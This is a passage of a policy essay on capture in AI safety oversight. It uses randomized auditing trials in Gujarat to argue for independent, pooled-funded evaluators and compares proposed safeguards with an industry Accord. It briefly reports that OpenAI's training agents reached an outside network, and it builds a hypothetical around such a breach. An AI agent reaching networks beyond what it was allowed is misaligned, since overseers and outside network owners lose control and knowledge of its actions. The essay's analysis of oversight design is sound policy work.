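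The government's treatment of the two companies shows the difficulty. It made Anthropic withdraw its models, but asked OpenAI to limit a release. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman of Trump's supporters, so the harsher treatment of Anthropic may have been political, or its models may have been more dangerous. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the government has published no criteria for judging the decisions. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release any information about the testing framework.

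This is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the industry did not bring it about. It could become capture if a company learned how to get the same power used against a competitor. Written criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would make that harder while still letting officials act quickly in an emergency.

### A trial that changed how auditors get paid

Factories in western India provide better evidence of whether auditors favor the people who pay them than scandals such as Enron, which people usually cite.

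Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Working with the regulator over two years, they studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly assigning 233 to the new system and leaving the other 240 under the old one.

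The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Technicians from outside the audit firms repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit, which suggests that the auditors were writing down whatever would pass.

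Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so better auditors cannot explain the whole difference. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator adopted random assignment for the whole state in 2015.

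#### How much of this applies to AI

The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that the same auditors report differently when the client stops choosing and paying them, since nothing about it is specific to pollution. It suggests that Anthropic's preference for pooled funding is right, and that Accenture's professionalism is not enough to resolve the conflict of interest.

Other parts would be hard to copy. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions with a probe and compare the result with a legal limit. An AI evaluator often has to judge whether a model would behave well in situations that no test has reproduced, and two honest evaluators may disagree. It is also harder to pay evaluators for accuracy when the right answer is never known, or is known only after an accident.

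Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. With three qualified AI evaluators and three developers, a developer would still draw its preferred evaluator a third of the time, and an evaluator who wanted future work would have to please the same few companies. Developers also reasonably worry about giving outsiders access to trade secrets, which is much less of a concern for chemical plants.

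The repeat measurements might transfer to AI better than the random assignment. A second team could rerun a sample of the first team's tests on the same model, or reread a sample of the transcripts it relied on. A large gap between the two teams' results would be informative even if neither team knew the truth about the model. But the four changes in Gujarat were made together, so the trial does not establish how well repeat checks would work alone.

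The trial also depended on a regulator that could close plants, which is why auditors' honest reports led them to clean up. Under the Accord, however, honest reports would go to a board committee.

#### What a second trial found about discretion

Another experiment in Gujarat by the same four economists complicates the case against official discretion. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that doubling the number of government inspections at some plants, with the extra visits assigned at random, barely improved compliance. Inspectors had targeted the visits they chose themselves much better, making as many as ten a year to some of the dirtiest plants. The researchers estimated that an inspection the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

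Letting regulators choose where to look therefore seems valuable, at least when they have some idea who the worst offenders are. An AI regulator should be free to spend most of its time on the developer that worries it most. The Commerce Department exercised a different kind of discretion in June, when it decided what counted as a violation. Published rules can limit that kind of discretion while still leaving a regulator plenty of freedom to choose where to look.

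### Safeguards against capture, applied to the Accord

Each safeguard in the table responds to a failure described above. The last column compares it with the Accord's four layers.

| Safeguard | Failure it responds to | What the Accord provides |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer assigns the evaluator | Plants in Gujarat chose auditors who passed them | Nothing on who chooses |
| A levy on all developers pays a set fee | Anthropic pays Accenture directly | Nothing on who pays |
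| The evaluator does no other major business with the developer | Andersen earned more from Enron's other work than from its audit | An "independent" auditor, with no test of independence |
| Evaluators earn competitive pay and wait before joining a company they assessed | Karpf's revolving door | Nothing |
| The developer can't withdraw access, and the evaluator publishes any refusal | Anthropic could decline METR's requests | No right of access |
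| A third party rules on redactions, and legislators can see the full report in confidence | Anthropic turned down the British committee | No duty to publish |
| A second team repeats a random sample of the work | Gujarat's false readings came to light only on re-measurement | An internal team checks the controls; nobody checks the auditor |
| A named agency must respond to serious findings by a deadline, under published criteria and with an appeal | OpenAI's executives brushed aside warnings; nobody can compare the government's decisions in June | A board committee, with no outside enforcer |

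A hypothetical case can show how much difference these would make. A signatory's internal team discovers that agents in training have reached an outside network, much as OpenAI's did in July. The team recommends stopping the run. The executives think they would lose their lead if they delayed by a month, so they block the agents' access to the network and continue the run.

Under the Accord as signed, the outside auditor might notice this at its next review. Because the company pays the auditor and can replace it, the auditor writes only that the controls need improvement. The board committee reads the report and requests a plan, which it receives. Every layer of oversight has met the Accord's requirements, yet the run has continued throughout, and the owners of the outside network may never find out.

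With the safeguards in place, an evaluator whom the company did not choose would already be on site and would send the finding to the agency and the board at the same time. The agency would have, say, ten days to order a halt or explain publicly why it had not. The company could appeal, and a second team would rerun part of the analysis in case the first had overreacted. The published version might omit the technical details, but the company would not decide what to omit.

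These safeguards have drawbacks. Ten days is a long time for an honest company with a false alarm, and an agency that fears blame may order too many halts. A few of the safeguards also conflict. A strict waiting period shrinks the pool of evaluators, which makes both random assignment and second teams harder to arrange. With so few qualified people, it would probably be sensible to start with a short waiting period and lengthen it as the profession grows.

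The signatories could adopt most of the measures in the table without waiting for Congress. They have already agreed to meet and set standards, and at those meetings they could create a common fund, have an outside panel choose evaluators, sign contracts that guarantee access for several years, and let a referee rule on redactions. Only a law could give an agency the power to stop a run or bind a developer that had not signed. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. An important test of the proposal is whether it takes the choice of evaluator away from Anthropic.
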